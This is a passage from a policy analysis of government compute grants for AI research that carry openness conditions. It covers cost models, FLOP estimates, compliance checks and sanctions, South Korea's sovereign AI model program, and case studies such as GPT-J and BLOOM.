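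How much this matters depends on how many firms the condition drives away and what the public gets from those that remain. Suppose a funded project brings the public a benefit S even if the results stay private, perhaps through new products, jobs and taxes, and an additional benefit B if the firm releases its work. If a share q of the firms would still accept with the condition attached, the average benefit per firm changes from S to q(S + B). The condition is worth having if

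B > S(1 − q)/q.

The release needs to be worth only a quarter as much as the private benefit if four in five firms stay, but three times as much if only one in four stays.

This calculation assumes that the compute stands idle when a firm turns down the grant, but in a crowded program the next applicant takes it. If that applicant is nearly as good and willing to publish, the program loses little by insisting on openness. The start-up argument is therefore much stronger for a new machine with spare capacity than for a program like INCITE, which turns away most new proposals. However, the next applicant may well be a university group, so a government program meant to support industry could gradually become another program for academics.

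The benefit S also counts only if the firm would not have done the work without the grant. A start-up that cannot raise money for compute may pass this test, but a large company that would otherwise have rented the machines does not, because the grant replaces its own spending. Value capture is therefore a serious objection to giving large companies free compute time, but a much weaker one when the recipients are start-ups.

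Grantors can also use eligibility rules to limit how much of a grant's value companies capture. In the US, the NAIRR pilot admits start-ups and small businesses only if they have federal grants, according to *NAIRR Program*, a page from Argonne's supercomputing centre, ALCF. The only such firms that get free compute are therefore those a federal agency has already chosen to support.

A program could also offer compute for private work at a reduced price, such as half the cost. The start-up with an L of $300,000 would then pay $100,000 for compute worth $200,000 and come out $90,000 ahead after paperwork. The public would recover half its money, and firms with a lower L could still choose to publish and pay nothing. If a start-up had no cash, the government could take a small equity stake instead, although few programs do so. Davies and Vipra describe the specific mechanisms for preventing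 value capture as underdeveloped, and add that other bodies, such as research funders, universities and regulators, control many of the levers.

### How much compute a grant provides

The dollar figures in the model are invented, but it is possible to calculate how much training a grant can support. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to the methods behind its database of AI models, multiplies four quantities:

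FLOP = number of chips × seconds of use × peak operations per second × utilisation.

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that a training run achieves. Epoch AI estimates it at around 30–50% for large runs. It falls short of 100% because chips spend time waiting for memory and for one another. The examples below use 40% and a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, roughly that of an NVIDIA H100 doing the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI training.

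A modest grant might provide 32 accelerators for 30 days:

32 × (30 × 86,400) × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP.

A very large one might provide 5,000 accelerators for 90 days:

5,000 × (90 × 86,400) × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

Training a language model takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in its training data, according to another Epoch AI formula. The modest grant could therefore train a model with 7 billion parameters on about 790 billion tokens, which would be a substantial project for a university group. The very large grant could train one with 70 billion parameters on about 37 trillion tokens.

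Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train GPT-4, released in 2023. The very large grant would cover about three quarters of that run. The largest training run known to Epoch AI is that of xAI's Grok 4, estimated at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which is about 32 times the very large grant and 15,000 times the modest one.

Most actual allocations fall between the two examples. The table applies the same 40% utilisation to the British and French allocations described earlier and to INCITE, which expects most awards on Oak Ridge's Frontier supercomputer to be between 500,000 and 2 million node-hours. Each node, one of the servers that make up the machine, has four AMD accelerators with a combined peak of about 1.5 × 10^15 operations per second.

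| Allocation | Machine time | Approximate FLOP | How many times larger Grok 4's run was |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK award for small and medium-sized firms, maximum | 20,000 GPU hours | 2.9 × 10^22 | 17,000 |
| Example: 32 accelerators for 30 days | 23,040 accelerator-hours | 3.3 × 10^22 | 15,000 |
| LightOn's training on Jean Zay, 2025 | 800,000 GPU hours | 1.2 × 10^24 | 430 |
| UK open access call, maximum on Isambard-AI | 1.4 million GPU hours | 2.0 × 10^24 | 250 |
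| INCITE on Frontier, expected range | 500,000 to 2 million node-hours | 1.1 × 10^24 to 4.4 × 10^24 | 450 to 110 |
| Example: 5,000 accelerators for 90 days | 10.8 million accelerator-hours | 1.6 × 10^25 | 32 |

INCITE expects to make awards of the same number of node-hours on Argonne's Aurora, whose nodes are rated about three times as fast. At 40% utilisation, the largest Aurora awards could therefore approach the 5,000-accelerator example. This means the most generous public programs can support training on roughly the scale of the best models of 2023, if one project gets the entire award and uses it for a single run.

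The gap between these grants and today's frontier is probably wider than the table suggests. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a *New York Times* figure of nearly 10^27 calculations for training OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, about twice the estimate for Grok 4. Outsiders have to rely on such estimates, and Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, urges companies to publish how much compute each model used, which they already know. Epoch AI treats even its most confident estimates as accurate only to within a factor of three. If the Grok 4 estimate were three times too high, the run would still be about ten times larger than the very large grant and thousands of times larger than the modest one.

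A frontier developer would hardly notice most of these grants. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the largest known AI data centre has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s. If the whole site worked on one job at the same utilisation, it could deliver the modest grant in under a minute and the very large one in about seven hours. The compute developers use matters more here than the compute they own, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. Another 5,000 H100s would have increased that total by 0.3%.

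The comparison in dollars is just as lopsided. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and related infrastructure between July and September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. That is $200,000 about every three minutes.

A bigger grant could change the result in the invented example. At an assumed price of $2 per accelerator-hour, 5,000 accelerators for 90 days would be worth $21.6 million, well above the $5.01 million that the large company required. But an L of $5 million is probably far too low for a frontier developer that has to release the weights of its best model. A company that spends nearly $10 billion a quarter on compute presumably expects its models to earn back much more than $21.6 million. The same company might accept a narrower condition, such as publishing the method behind one safety test, because L would be much smaller. To get the company to accept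 a condition that threatens its main product, a government would need some other source of influence.

Comparing grants with single training runs overstates how much of a developer's compute needs the grants cover. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and other research rather than final training runs. A developer that received exactly enough compute to repeat Grok 4's training run would still have to pay for the experiments needed to decide what to train.

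Programs with fixed budgets also fall further behind the frontier each year. Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while AI chip performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023. If both trends continue, a program would have to multiply its budget by about 3.4 every year to keep its grants at the same fraction of a frontier training run.

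## Checking compliance and responding to breaches

A recipient usually gets the compute before it has to release its model. Once the model is trained, the recipient may gain more by keeping it private than by releasing it as promised. Comparing the grant's value with the burden of its condition overlooks this risk, because it assumes that a recipient who accepts the condition will meet it. The grantor therefore needs a way to check whether the model was released and a way to respond if it was not.

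### What each check can show

A grantor can begin its checks with the application. The NAIRR Pilot's first call asked applicants for a publication plan, which gives the grantor a venue and a date to check later. Writing the plan also prompts the team to think about obstacles, such as a partner's claim on the results, before the work starts. The plan cannot show that the team will follow through. Applicants also had little reason to put much effort into it, because the whole request was limited to three pages and none of the six criteria for judging requests concerned publication.

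NAIRR expected updates of only about two paragraphs after one and three months, but even a short update can show that a team has not started or has changed its topic. A computing centre can also compare the update with its own usage records and question a team that reports steady training but has used only 2% of its hours. Few teams have results by the third month, so the second update is weak evidence of whether they will publish, but it is valuable as the last scheduled contact while the recipient still needs more compute. Under the later terms that Columbia University restates, the second update comes at month six of twelve, which leaves half a year without scheduled contact.

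The final report is the first document in which the recipient has to account for what it produced. The grantor can compare it with the original plan to see what is missing. But recipients write these reports themselves, often before any journal has made a decision. A recipient may then truthfully answer "under review", and the grantor still won't know whether the paper will be published. NAIRR's call mentions no later report and no penalty for results that stay unpublished. A short form a year later, on which recipients only had to provide links, would settle many of these cases with little effort.

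A grantor can also look for outputs without the recipient's help. If it requires papers to include a set acknowledgement sentence, as GENCI does, it can search publication databases for the name of the program or machine. This finds papers that teams forgot to report or that appear years later. A search that finds nothing is harder to interpret, because the project may have failed, the paper may be in review, or the authors may have left the sentence out. NAIRR posts project titles and lead researchers' names, so outsiders can search for outputs too.

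To check code and weights, an inspector has to open the files. They can read the licence, load the model, rerun the tests and compare the scores with the published ones. This establishes that the model works roughly as the team described, but not that the team released its best version rather than an earlier or smaller one. A grantor can narrow this gap by asking for a cryptographic hash of the final weights when the run ends. The hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file, so the grantor can later compare it with the released file's hash without having held the model.

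An inspector can also test whether the stated training figures fit together. Upstage's *Solar Open2 250B* is the download page for a model that Upstage, a South Korean start-up, developed in a government program. Upstage reports about 12 trillion training tokens and 2 million GPU hours on NVIDIA B200 chips. The model has 250 billion parameters, of which it uses about 15 billion for each token. By the usual rule of six operations per active parameter per token, training took

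6 × (15 × 10^9) × (12 × 10^12) ≈ 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP.

A B200 has a peak speed of about 2.25 × 10^15 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. At 40% utilisation, 2 million hours would supply about 6.5 × 10^24 FLOP, six times as much. This gap is not evidence of wrongdoing, because the hours may include experiments and later stages of training, and models that use only some of their parameters at a time often run less efficiently. But an inspector could ask the team to explain the gap, and the team would need its training records to answer.

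### Sanctions when the compute is gone

Suppose that V is the value to the recipient of everything the grantor can still withhold or reclaim, and d is the chance that the grantor notices a breach and acts on it. Leaving reputation and conscience aside, a recipient that has used all its compute will release its work only if

L ≤ d × V,

where L is again what the recipient loses by meeting the condition. Better checks raise d, but if V is zero they make no difference. An academic with an L of zero complies anyway. The start-up in the earlier example, which loses $100,000 by releasing its model, does so only if it has at least that much at stake.

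Refusing to renew the grant is the simplest sanction and needs no legal action. It works on groups that need the same machine every year, as many university laboratories do, but hardly at all on a company that wanted to train only one model. The grantor also has to keep records that link each new application to the promises the applicant made under earlier grants.

Suspending an account has an immediate effect, but only while the recipient still has compute hours left. It suits breaches during the project, such as a missing update or a forbidden use. It is less useful for enforcing a duty to publish, because the recipient has usually used all the hours by the time that duty falls due.

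Repayment avoids the timing problem because the recipient can return money after it has used the compute. The grantor has to set a price for the hours, and programs such as INCITE already do this by charging proprietary users the full cost. A contract could state that a recipient who has not published by the deadline becomes a proprietary user and owes that charge. A firm would then publish whenever doing so costs it less than the charge. Collecting the money may be difficult, since a start-up may have none and a public funder may not want to sue a university over a late paper.

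Publishing a list of overdue projects takes little work. NAIRR could add an outputs column to the project list it already maintains. The list mostly affects people who care about their standing with other researchers. It could also shame teams whose experiments failed, unless the grantor lets them record a reason.

### Releasing compute in stages

A grantor can keep V above zero by holding some of the compute back. Suppose it withholds a share s until the recipient has released the work done with the rest, and has no other sanction. Suppose also that L falls evenly on all the work. Releasing the first part costs the recipient (1 − s)L, and the compute still to come is worth sG. The recipient therefore releases the first part if

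s ≥ L/(G + L).

For the start-up, with G at $200,000 and L at $100,000, the grantor has to hold back at least a third of the compute. Once the start-up has received that third, it has no financial reason to release what it produces with it. Dividing the grant into more stages reduces the amount of work left unprotected in this way. With ten equal stages, and G larger than L, only the last tenth of the work is unprotected, because the grantor has no further compute to withhold.

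The assumption of even costs is weak for a single training run, where nearly all of L falls on the finished weights because a half-trained model is of little use to anyone. To secure those weights, the grantor has to withhold compute that the recipient will want afterwards, for fine-tuning or for its next model. Staging therefore suits a series of models much better than one long run.

Reviewing each stage also costs money, and chips can stand idle while the recipient waits for a decision. For a small award, the reviewers' time could easily cost more than the compute.

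### What happened when research funders enforced their rules

Research funders often pay multi-year grants in instalments, so they can withhold money from grantees who break the conditions. In 2012, the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) both announced that they would start doing this to enforce their open-access mandates, which require grant-funded papers to be free to read. Physics Today's *Funding agencies punish researchers who don't comply with open access policy* reports the early results. NIH began delaying awards in July 2013, and its compliance rate rose from 75% to 82%. Wellcome withheld 63 payments in a year, and its compliance rate rose from 55% in March 2012 to 69%.

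The share of papers that broke the rule fell by a little under a third at both funders, from 25% to 18% at NIH and from 45% to 31% at Wellcome. Sixty-three payments is a small number for a funder of Wellcome's size, so much of the improvement there probably came from researchers who never lost any money. NIH did not count the awards it delayed, so nobody can make the same comparison there. Neither funder had a control group, so compliance might have risen anyway.

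The largest study, by Vincent Larivière and Cassidy Sugimoto in *Nature* in 2018, examined about 1.3 million papers subject to the mandates of 12 funders in North America and Europe and found that two-thirds were free to read. About half of the free papers were available both in a repository and on a journal's website, according to The Publication Plan's *Do authors comply with funder-mandated open access policies?* (2018). The share of papers that were free to read varied widely by funder. The Open Scholarship Policy Observatory, a Canadian project that tracks such policies, puts it at about 90% for NIH and Wellcome and 23% for Canada's Social Sciences and Humanities Research Council.

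The sanctions probably don't account for the whole difference. NIH and Wellcome fund mostly biomedical research, which has a large and long-established public repository, so their researchers could deposit papers more easily. Larivière and Sugimoto found that the open share had been rising since 2009, four years before NIH delayed its first award. However, they also found that the funder appeared to matter more than the culture of the discipline, as EASE's *One-third of authors do not comply with OA rules* (2018) notes in its summary. Withholding money probably helps, particularly when compliance is easy, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

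These rates leave out projects that published nothing, a kind of failure that matters a great deal for compute grants. Larivière and Sugimoto started from published papers and checked whether people could read them for free. To measure its true compliance rate, a compute program would have to start from its list of awards.

Papers also suit this kind of checking much better than models. A paper has a permanent identifier, a fixed text and often a line naming its funder, so software can search for free copies of a million papers. A model may exist in dozens of versions with similar names, and its developer can replace or delete the files. Running one also takes powerful hardware. Upstage lists four NVIDIA H200 chips as the minimum for Solar Open2 and recommends eight. The hardest question, which South Korea had to answer in public, is who trained the model, because a developer can start from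 someone else's weights and train them a little further.

### South Korea's sovereign AI model program

In June 2025, South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT invited teams to build an "independent AI foundation model", a general-purpose model that others could adapt. The model was to reach at least 95% of the performance of leading models from the previous six months. Each team would start with about 500 GPUs and could progress to more than 1,000, while the ministry narrowed the field every six months, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Korean-Style ChatGPT in the Works*. The government's share of each team's funding depended partly on how open the team would make its model.

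The ministry chose five of fifteen applicants that August: Naver Cloud, Upstage, SK Telecom, NC AI and LG AI Research. It praised them for proposing to train their models from scratch and to let other companies use the models commercially. Three received either 512 B200 chips or 1,024 of the older H100s. Naver Cloud and SK Telecom got none at first because the program was renting GPUs from them, according to The Asia Business Daily's *High Scores for In-House Model Development and Open Source Policies*. The threat of losing the next stage of free compute was presumably weaker for those two than for the others.

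The argument over original training began on 1 January 2026, when the head of another AI start-up claimed that Upstage had derived its model Solar Open 100B from GLM-4.5-Air, made by the Chinese company Zhipu AI. He had compared the two models' LayerNorm parameters, a small set of numbers that rescale signals between layers, and found 96.8% similarity in some parts. Upstage responded the next day by disclosing the model's full training record at a public session, according to the Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*.

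The similarity was weak evidence because developers commonly start these parameters at the same value and training often moves them only modestly, so two unrelated models can look alike. A training record is much stronger evidence because it shows the model's error falling from a random start, which is difficult to fake convincingly. Digital Today reported that Upstage had reused some open-source code for running the model and that it corrected the licence notice. The dispute ended with a public apology and technical verification, according to *South Korea's AI-model plagiarism spat ends fast, leaving hard questions* (Yoo, 2026).

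Two weeks later, the ministry eliminated Naver Cloud for failing the originality requirement. Naver's model used encoders, which turn video and sound into numbers a language model can process, and Naver had copied their weights unchanged from an existing open model. The ministry accepted that developers often use outside encoders and that Naver had broken no licence, but it required teams to start from fresh weights and train them themselves. Naver replied that it had encoders of its own and that the borrowed part was small, but the ministry disregarded this because it came too late. The ministry also dropped NC AI, which had missed a benchmark threshold, according to Digital Today's *Government to add one elite team in homegrown foundation model project*.

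The ministry learned of the borrowed weights from Naver's own technical report. Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea's Sovereign AI Project* (2026), a translation of the ministry's press briefing, records that officials also cleared the other teams after verifying their technical reports. Relying on these reports gives teams a reason to disclose less about where their weights came from, because that makes them harder to disqualify. A grantor could weaken this incentive by punishing undisclosed reuse more severely than disclosed reuse, and by requiring every team to submit training records like those Upstage produced under pressure.

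The rule was also less clear than it should have been. The ministry said its guidelines contained examples and Naver had never asked about encoders, but it promised more detailed standards for the next stage, with scores that would depend on how much of the training a team had done itself. The Asia Business Daily's *Fate Determined by Originality Criteria* (2026) adds that eliminated teams had ten days to object. A written ruling on borrowed components during the project would have given Naver time to replace them.

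The consequences were fairly mild. The ministry opened an extra place and let eliminated teams apply without their elimination counting against them, but Naver Cloud, NC AI and Kakao said they were not considering it, Financial News (2026) reported. The ministry let the three remaining teams continue without waiting for a fourth, because their rented GPUs would otherwise have sat idle. In February it added a start-up, Motif Technologies, and gave it the use of 768 B200 GPUs. Motif promised to release its weights, code and optimisation libraries for commercial use, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Motif Technologies Selected in Additional Dokpamo Call*.

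The ministry eliminated Motif in August 2026 after one round, although its model had the best score of the four on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a widely used benchmark. The review gave 40 points to benchmarks, 35 to expert assessment and 25 to users' assessments. *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (Lee, 2026) quotes a vice minister who said that Motif had done less well on usability and applicability. The ministry at first kept the teams' scores private, but released them on 27 August after Motif filed a formal objection (Kim, 2026, *Ministry of Science and ICT Releases Detailed Scores for Second Round*). The benchmark scores below come from *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* (Lee, 2026).

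| Team | Intelligence Index | Ministry's total, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom | 35 | 70.6 |
| Upstage | 37 | 69.9 |
| LG AI Research | 31 | 69.0 |
| Motif Technologies | 47 | 65.8 |

Motif missed the next stage by 3.2 points. In that stage, each surviving team would get about 1,000 B200s for six months. The ministry estimated the rental cost at 40 billion won per team, or about $30 million, according to An (2026) in the Korean-language article *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억*. Teams therefore have good reason to contest every criterion. The ministry said it had agreed the criteria with all four teams. It had also asked Artificial Analysis about complaints that developers had tuned models to the benchmark, and the company found no evidence of systematic memorisation. Experts interviewed by Seo (2026), in the Korean-language article *독파모 3차 평가 어떻게*, wanted the ministry to set specific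 usability targets in advance. One also proposed recording exactly which model version and system the reviewers tested, so that others could repeat the assessment.

None of the three eliminations was for failing to release a model. The ministry rewarded promises of openness when it chose the teams and set their funding, but the reviews were based on originality, performance and usefulness. The program is therefore good evidence that a government can stop supplying compute to a large company partway through a project, but much weaker evidence that staged reviews make companies open their models. To check the promises, a reviewer would also have to read the licence terms as well as confirm that the files exist. For example, Upstage released Solar Open2 under its own licence, so whether other companies can use it commercially depends on those terms.

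Staged compute also gives recipients a reason to comply only if they expect to receive the later stages. *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (Nam, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the Korean government was reviewing whether to hold the final evaluation. The ministry has since confirmed the evaluation and expects to pick two finalists in February 2027, instead of by the original target of the end of 2026. But it plans a separate program for frontier models, with 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) from March 2027. *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) reports doubts about whether the two winners will still get the promised support.

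## Judging whether conditions changed research practice

Compliance rates, such as those for open-access mandates, don't measure whether a condition changed anything, because they include recipients that would have released their work anyway. To judge a condition's effect, an evaluator has to compare what recipients did with what they would have done without it.

A conditional grant can change research practice in three ways, and each requires its own comparison. The access effect is the work that the compute made possible, compared with what the same team would have done without the grant. The condition effect is the extra openness that the grant's terms produced, compared with what the same team would have done with the same compute but without those terms. Spillover is openness that spreads to work done without the grant, for example when a recipient starts posting code for its other projects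 or a colleague copies the habit. To measure spillover, an evaluator has to look at people and projects the program did not support.

The three effects need not occur together. A grant to a laboratory that already releases everything may have a large access effect and no condition effect, while a small grant to a secretive company could have a large condition effect and little access effect.

### What a count of papers can show

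Programs most often measure their results by counting papers that acknowledge their support. At best, an acknowledgement shows that a team had access to the machine and used it for work it published. It doesn't show whether the team needed that particular machine or whether the condition influenced its decision to publish.

*Technological Breakthroughs and the Progress of Science* (Aldighieri and Malpassi, 2026) examines how computers changed American universities between 1950 and 1970. The authors thank the NAIRR Pilot for computing resources from the companies SambaNova and Groq, so NAIRR could fairly count the paper as an output. But they also had a dissertation grant and university support, and might have done the study without NAIRR, perhaps more slowly. They posted the draft on a personal website, as economists commonly do with unfinished papers, so its availability is hardly evidence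 that NAIRR's terms made them more open.

Paper counts based on acknowledgements are also incomplete. Boudou and McKeon (2024), in *Innovation Under Resource Constraints*, found 3,856 papers from XSEDE, the US supercomputer-sharing program that preceded ACCESS, by searching acknowledgements. They found another 922 in a database where researchers could report their own publications, so the acknowledgement search had missed about a fifth of the papers they found. Bianchini, Geuna and Shermatov (2025), in *Scientific Discovery in the Age of AI and Supercomputing*, estimate that their acknowledgement search caught 62–70% of the papers that used high-performance computing.

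AI papers may be worse at reporting funding and compute. Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, used a language model to search 6,517 conference papers about large general-purpose models. It found details of the funding country and agency in only 15.3% of them and the number of GPUs in 16.5%. The language model missed some details that human readers found, but survey answers from the papers' first authors confirm that papers leave a lot out. For 46% of 140 papers that gave a GPU count, the first author said they had used more, often for experiments left out of the paper. A program that relied on published papers would therefore underestimate both how many projects it supported and how much compute they needed.

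### What well-known recipients would have done anyway

Case histories can be better evidence of the conditions' effect, because they sometimes record what a team planned before it received the compute. The table compares five projects that released models trained with granted compute.

| Project | Compute | Terms on openness | What the team released | Earlier commitment to openness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
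| GPT-J (2021) | Free TPUs from Google | "Expected" to share research by papers, code, blog posts or other means | Weights, code, a demo and a blog post | The group formed to replicate GPT-3 openly |
| GPT-NeoX-20B (2022) | Free GPUs from CoreWeave | Publish the weights, among other things | Weights, code and a paper | The group had already planned to publish |
| timm image models | Free TPUs from Google | Same as GPT-J | New weights and training recipes | The open-source library probably came first |
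| BLOOM (2022) | Time on Jean Zay, worth €3 million | Publish results, under terms dated 2023 | Weights | The project's full name includes "open-science" and "open-access" |
| Solar Open2 (2026) | GPUs from South Korea's sovereign AI program | Promises of openness counted in selection and funding | Weights, under the company's own licence | The company released an earlier model's weights in 2023 |

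EleutherAI, a group of volunteers who met on Discord in 2020, created GPT-J. The group wanted to build an open equivalent of GPT-3, a language model whose weights OpenAI kept private. One member already had access to Google's free TPUs from an earlier project. According to EleutherAI (2021), the group trained the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J on spare TPUs while waiting for other hardware, and the model performed about as well as the GPT-3 version closest to it in size.

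Access to the compute probably made a large difference, since unpaid volunteers had no obvious way to buy so much machine time. Eric Hallahan, an EleutherAI volunteer, says in GPT-J's documentation that the project "would not have been possible" without compute from Google's program and EleutherAI.

The condition effect was probably close to zero. A blog post would have satisfied Google, but EleutherAI also released the weights under Apache 2.0, a licence that allows commercial use, according to the model page *GPT-J 6B*. Its *Why Release a Large Language Model* argues that some important safety research requires access to a large model's weights, and that the GPT-3 paper had already done most of the damage by showing how simple such a model was to build. A group with these views would not need a grant condition to release a model. In the earlier cost model, EleutherAI's L was zero or negative.

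But EleutherAI's history also suggests how a condition might affect a willing recipient. Before GPT-J, the group trained two smaller models, called GPT-Neo, on Google's TPUs. It then left the weights in storage for several months before releasing them in March 2021. The volunteers didn't want to keep the weights secret, but they were busy with problems in their code and didn't expect people to care much about small models. If Google's terms had set a release date, the group might have released the weights sooner.

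The release of the group's next large model supports this idea. In February 2022 EleutherAI announced GPT-NeoX-20B and promised to release the weights and a technical paper a week later. EleutherAI describes that week as a "mad dash" to finish the documentation, and it met the deadline. One self-imposed deadline isn't much evidence, but it suggests that evaluators should measure when recipients release their work as well as whether they do.

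CoreWeave, a cloud company, supplied the GPUs for GPT-NeoX-20B under much firmer terms than Google's. EleutherAI had to thank the company loudly, distil the model (train a smaller one to imitate it that would be cheaper to run) and publish the weights for anyone to use. This is a rare example of a grant condition that explicitly covers weights. EleutherAI was going to distil and release the model anyway. When it announced the deal to its members in January 2021, it said these were "already things we had planned". It wrote this before training the model, which makes it better evidence than a later recollection would be.

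CoreWeave's compute did change what the group could build. Cottier (2022) reports in *Drivers of large language model diffusion* that EleutherAI paid nothing for the project's compute and that its free TPUs had not been enough for a model on GPT-3's scale. But GPT-J shows that the group could train a respectable model without CoreWeave, so the added compute took it from 6 billion parameters to 20 billion. The original plan had been to match GPT-3, which has 175 billion. CoreWeave also benefited, by testing its hardware on a demanding job and by offering the finished model through its paid-computing partnership a week before the public could download the weights.

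Ross Wightman's timm is a library of image-recognition models with almost 800 sets of trained weights. In Google's *Researcher Spotlight*, a page of testimonials from recipients, Wightman calls the free TPUs "instrumental" for improving the library's training recipes and adding weights he trained himself. He used them to rebuild two Google Research model designs in PyTorch, a rival to Google's own software. He describes the grant as expanding timm, so the library and its open licence probably predate the grant. Without it, he would presumably have trained fewer models for timm but still released them.

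BLOOM's compute was far more expensive. CNRS, France's national research agency, and GENCI provided €3 million of computing time to BigScience, the collaboration that built the model. Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly released models, largely initiated BigScience. A loose collaboration seems unlikely to have found that sum elsewhere, so the access effect was again probably large. But openness was part of the project's design, as the model's full name, BigScience Large Open-science Open-access Multilingual Language Model, makes clear. The agencies may well have supported BLOOM because it would be open, in which case openness led to the grant rather than the other way round. GENCI's 2023 terms leave decisions about weights to recipients, and LightOn later put Scribe to commercial use, which also suggests that the teams' own aims mattered more than the terms.

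Solar Open2 is the most recent of the five and the hardest to judge. Upstage had already released the weights of a much smaller model, SOLAR 10.7B, about 18 months before South Korea invited teams to apply. But a 250-billion-parameter model is a more valuable thing to give away, and the program rewarded promises of openness, so the condition may have affected how much Upstage released and how permissive it made the licence. Finding out would require knowing what plans Upstage had for its next model before the program began.

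The cases fit a broader pattern on access. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, which summarises Cottier's research, ranks sponsored compute as the second most important factor that sped up the development of models like GPT-3, after publicity about what GPT-3 could do. This ranking is one researcher's judgement from nine case studies. It covers who managed to build models, not whether sponsors' terms made the builders more willing to share them.

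### Recipients that kept work unpublished

These five projects are famous because they released something, so they cannot show how often recipients don't. Google presumably chose its testimonials to make the program look good, but they include a few cases where some or all of the work was apparently not released. Sayak Paul writes that he and some friends built a system for colourising images but never published it, although he did publish other research from the program. Wisdom d'Almeida used the TPUs for a master's thesis on generating reports from chest X-rays. The thesis is not online, but d'Almeida presented some follow-up work at symposia. Ernesto Mboana, a web developer in Mozambique, put his models into an education service and a news site, and mentions no paper or code.

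None of the three appears to have broken Google's loose terms, and the company advertised all three projects. This makes the condition hard to judge, because a recipient can leave a project unpublished without anyone having to decide whether that broke a rule.

Data from XSEDE give a better idea of how common this is. Boudou and McKeon identified the lead researcher's publications for 951 of 1,063 grants. For 230 of those 951 (24%), they found no paper that either acknowledged XSEDE or had been reported to the program by the researcher. Some of these projects must have failed, and others probably led to papers that didn't acknowledge XSEDE by oversight, so 24% is too high as an estimate of deliberate withholding, but these grants are still a large group for an evaluator to leave out.

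The most interesting recipients are those with something to lose by being open. InstaDeep, an AI company, joined Google's program in 2022 and came to use it as the main infrastructure for all its research. It has since published biological models in journals and released several open-source tools for reinforcement learning. A company has commercial reasons to keep such work private, so Google's expectation of openness could have made a difference. But InstaDeep might have released the tools anyway, since open-source projects help companies recruit researchers. An evaluator could compare the share of its projects that it released before and after 2022, but other things about the company will have changed too.

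### What studies of compute access have measured

Most studies of compute and research output compare institutions or papers that had a lot of compute with those that had little, and the differences they find are usually impressive. Bianchini and colleagues examined more than five million papers and estimated that a paper had about a 5% chance of introducing a new term that later papers reused if it used neither AI nor high-performance computing, 7–8% if it used one of them, and 16% if it used both. Hao and colleagues found that institutions with more computing power tended to produce more cited work, and that the link was weaker when computing power was measured by a simple count of GPUs.

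Laboratories with more compute also tend to have more money, better-known researchers and stronger students. Bianchini and colleagues adjusted for authors' affiliations and previous citations, but still warn that capable researchers and elite institutions may simply adopt the technology earlier. This selection effect can be large. Aldighieri and Malpassi found that researchers who took up early computers received 4.3 times as many citations as those who did not, even after statistical controls.

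Comparing universities has the same weakness. HPCwire's *Making the Case for HPC Just Got Easier* (2015) describes a Clemson University study that divided 212 institutions into those with a machine on the TOP500 list of the world's fastest supercomputers and those without one. The researchers measured how efficiently each institution used its faculty and graduate students to produce publications and doctorates, and found some of the largest benefits in chemistry. But a university that can afford such a machine may also be better run in other ways. *Quantitative analysis of the value of investment in research facilities* (2025) instead follows one university, Purdue, from 1999 to 2020. It relates publications, grants and doctorates to the university's computing capacity and the number of staff who supported users. But computing capacity and academic output both tend to grow over two decades,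 whether or not one causes the other.

Two studies come much closer to measuring cause and effect. Aldighieri and Malpassi used differences in when 184 American universities built their computing centres between 1951 and 1969, which arose partly from how the universities happened to raise the money. They compared universities that had just got a computer with similar ones still waiting, and subjects that had relied heavily on hand calculation before 1945 with those that had not. In the physical and social sciences, publications rose by about 31% in the subfields that depended most on calculation and by about 17% in those that depended on it least. We would expect this pattern if computers helped mainly where a lack of computing power had been holding research back.

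Boudou and McKeon's study of XSEDE is closer to a modern compute grant. A committee of about 60 researchers first recommended how much compute each project needed, without knowing how much was available. Demand always exceeded supply, so the program then used a formula to reduce the recommendations until they fitted. How much a project lost depended on how busy the machines were that quarter, which had nothing to do with the project's quality. Two equally good projects with the same needs could therefore receive different shares of what they needed. For each grant, the researchers calculated

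share allocated = compute received ÷ compute recommended.

They then related the share of needed compute that each project received to its number of papers, holding constant the recommended amount, the proportion of the project's funding that came from NSF (which the formula favoured), the field and the starting year. Across 711 grants, receiving ten percentage points more of the compute a project needed led to about 15% more papers. Teams with a larger share also worked on less-studied topics. Their papers appeared in journals of about the same quality, and average citations did not change significantly.

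This is good evidence that extra compute changes what researchers produce. It doesn't measure the effect of getting no compute, because every grant in the sample had led to at least one paper. A 15% increase is more than proportional for most projects, which received 90% of what they needed on average. That could happen if the basic work uses up the first hours and each additional paper takes fewer.

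None of these studies isolates the effect of an openness condition. They mainly measure papers, citations, topics and doctorates, and none compares researchers who received the same compute under different openness terms. One possible comparison comes from the history of university computing, where NSF required universities to give the whole campus access to the computers it funded, while manufacturers donated machines to several other universities. If the donors did not require campus-wide access and the two groups of universities were otherwise alike, comparing them would give some evidence about the effect of requiring universities to share machines, but not about the effect of requiring researchers to share results.

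There appears to be no comparable study of cloud credits or of NAIRR.

### Comparing applicants around the cut-off

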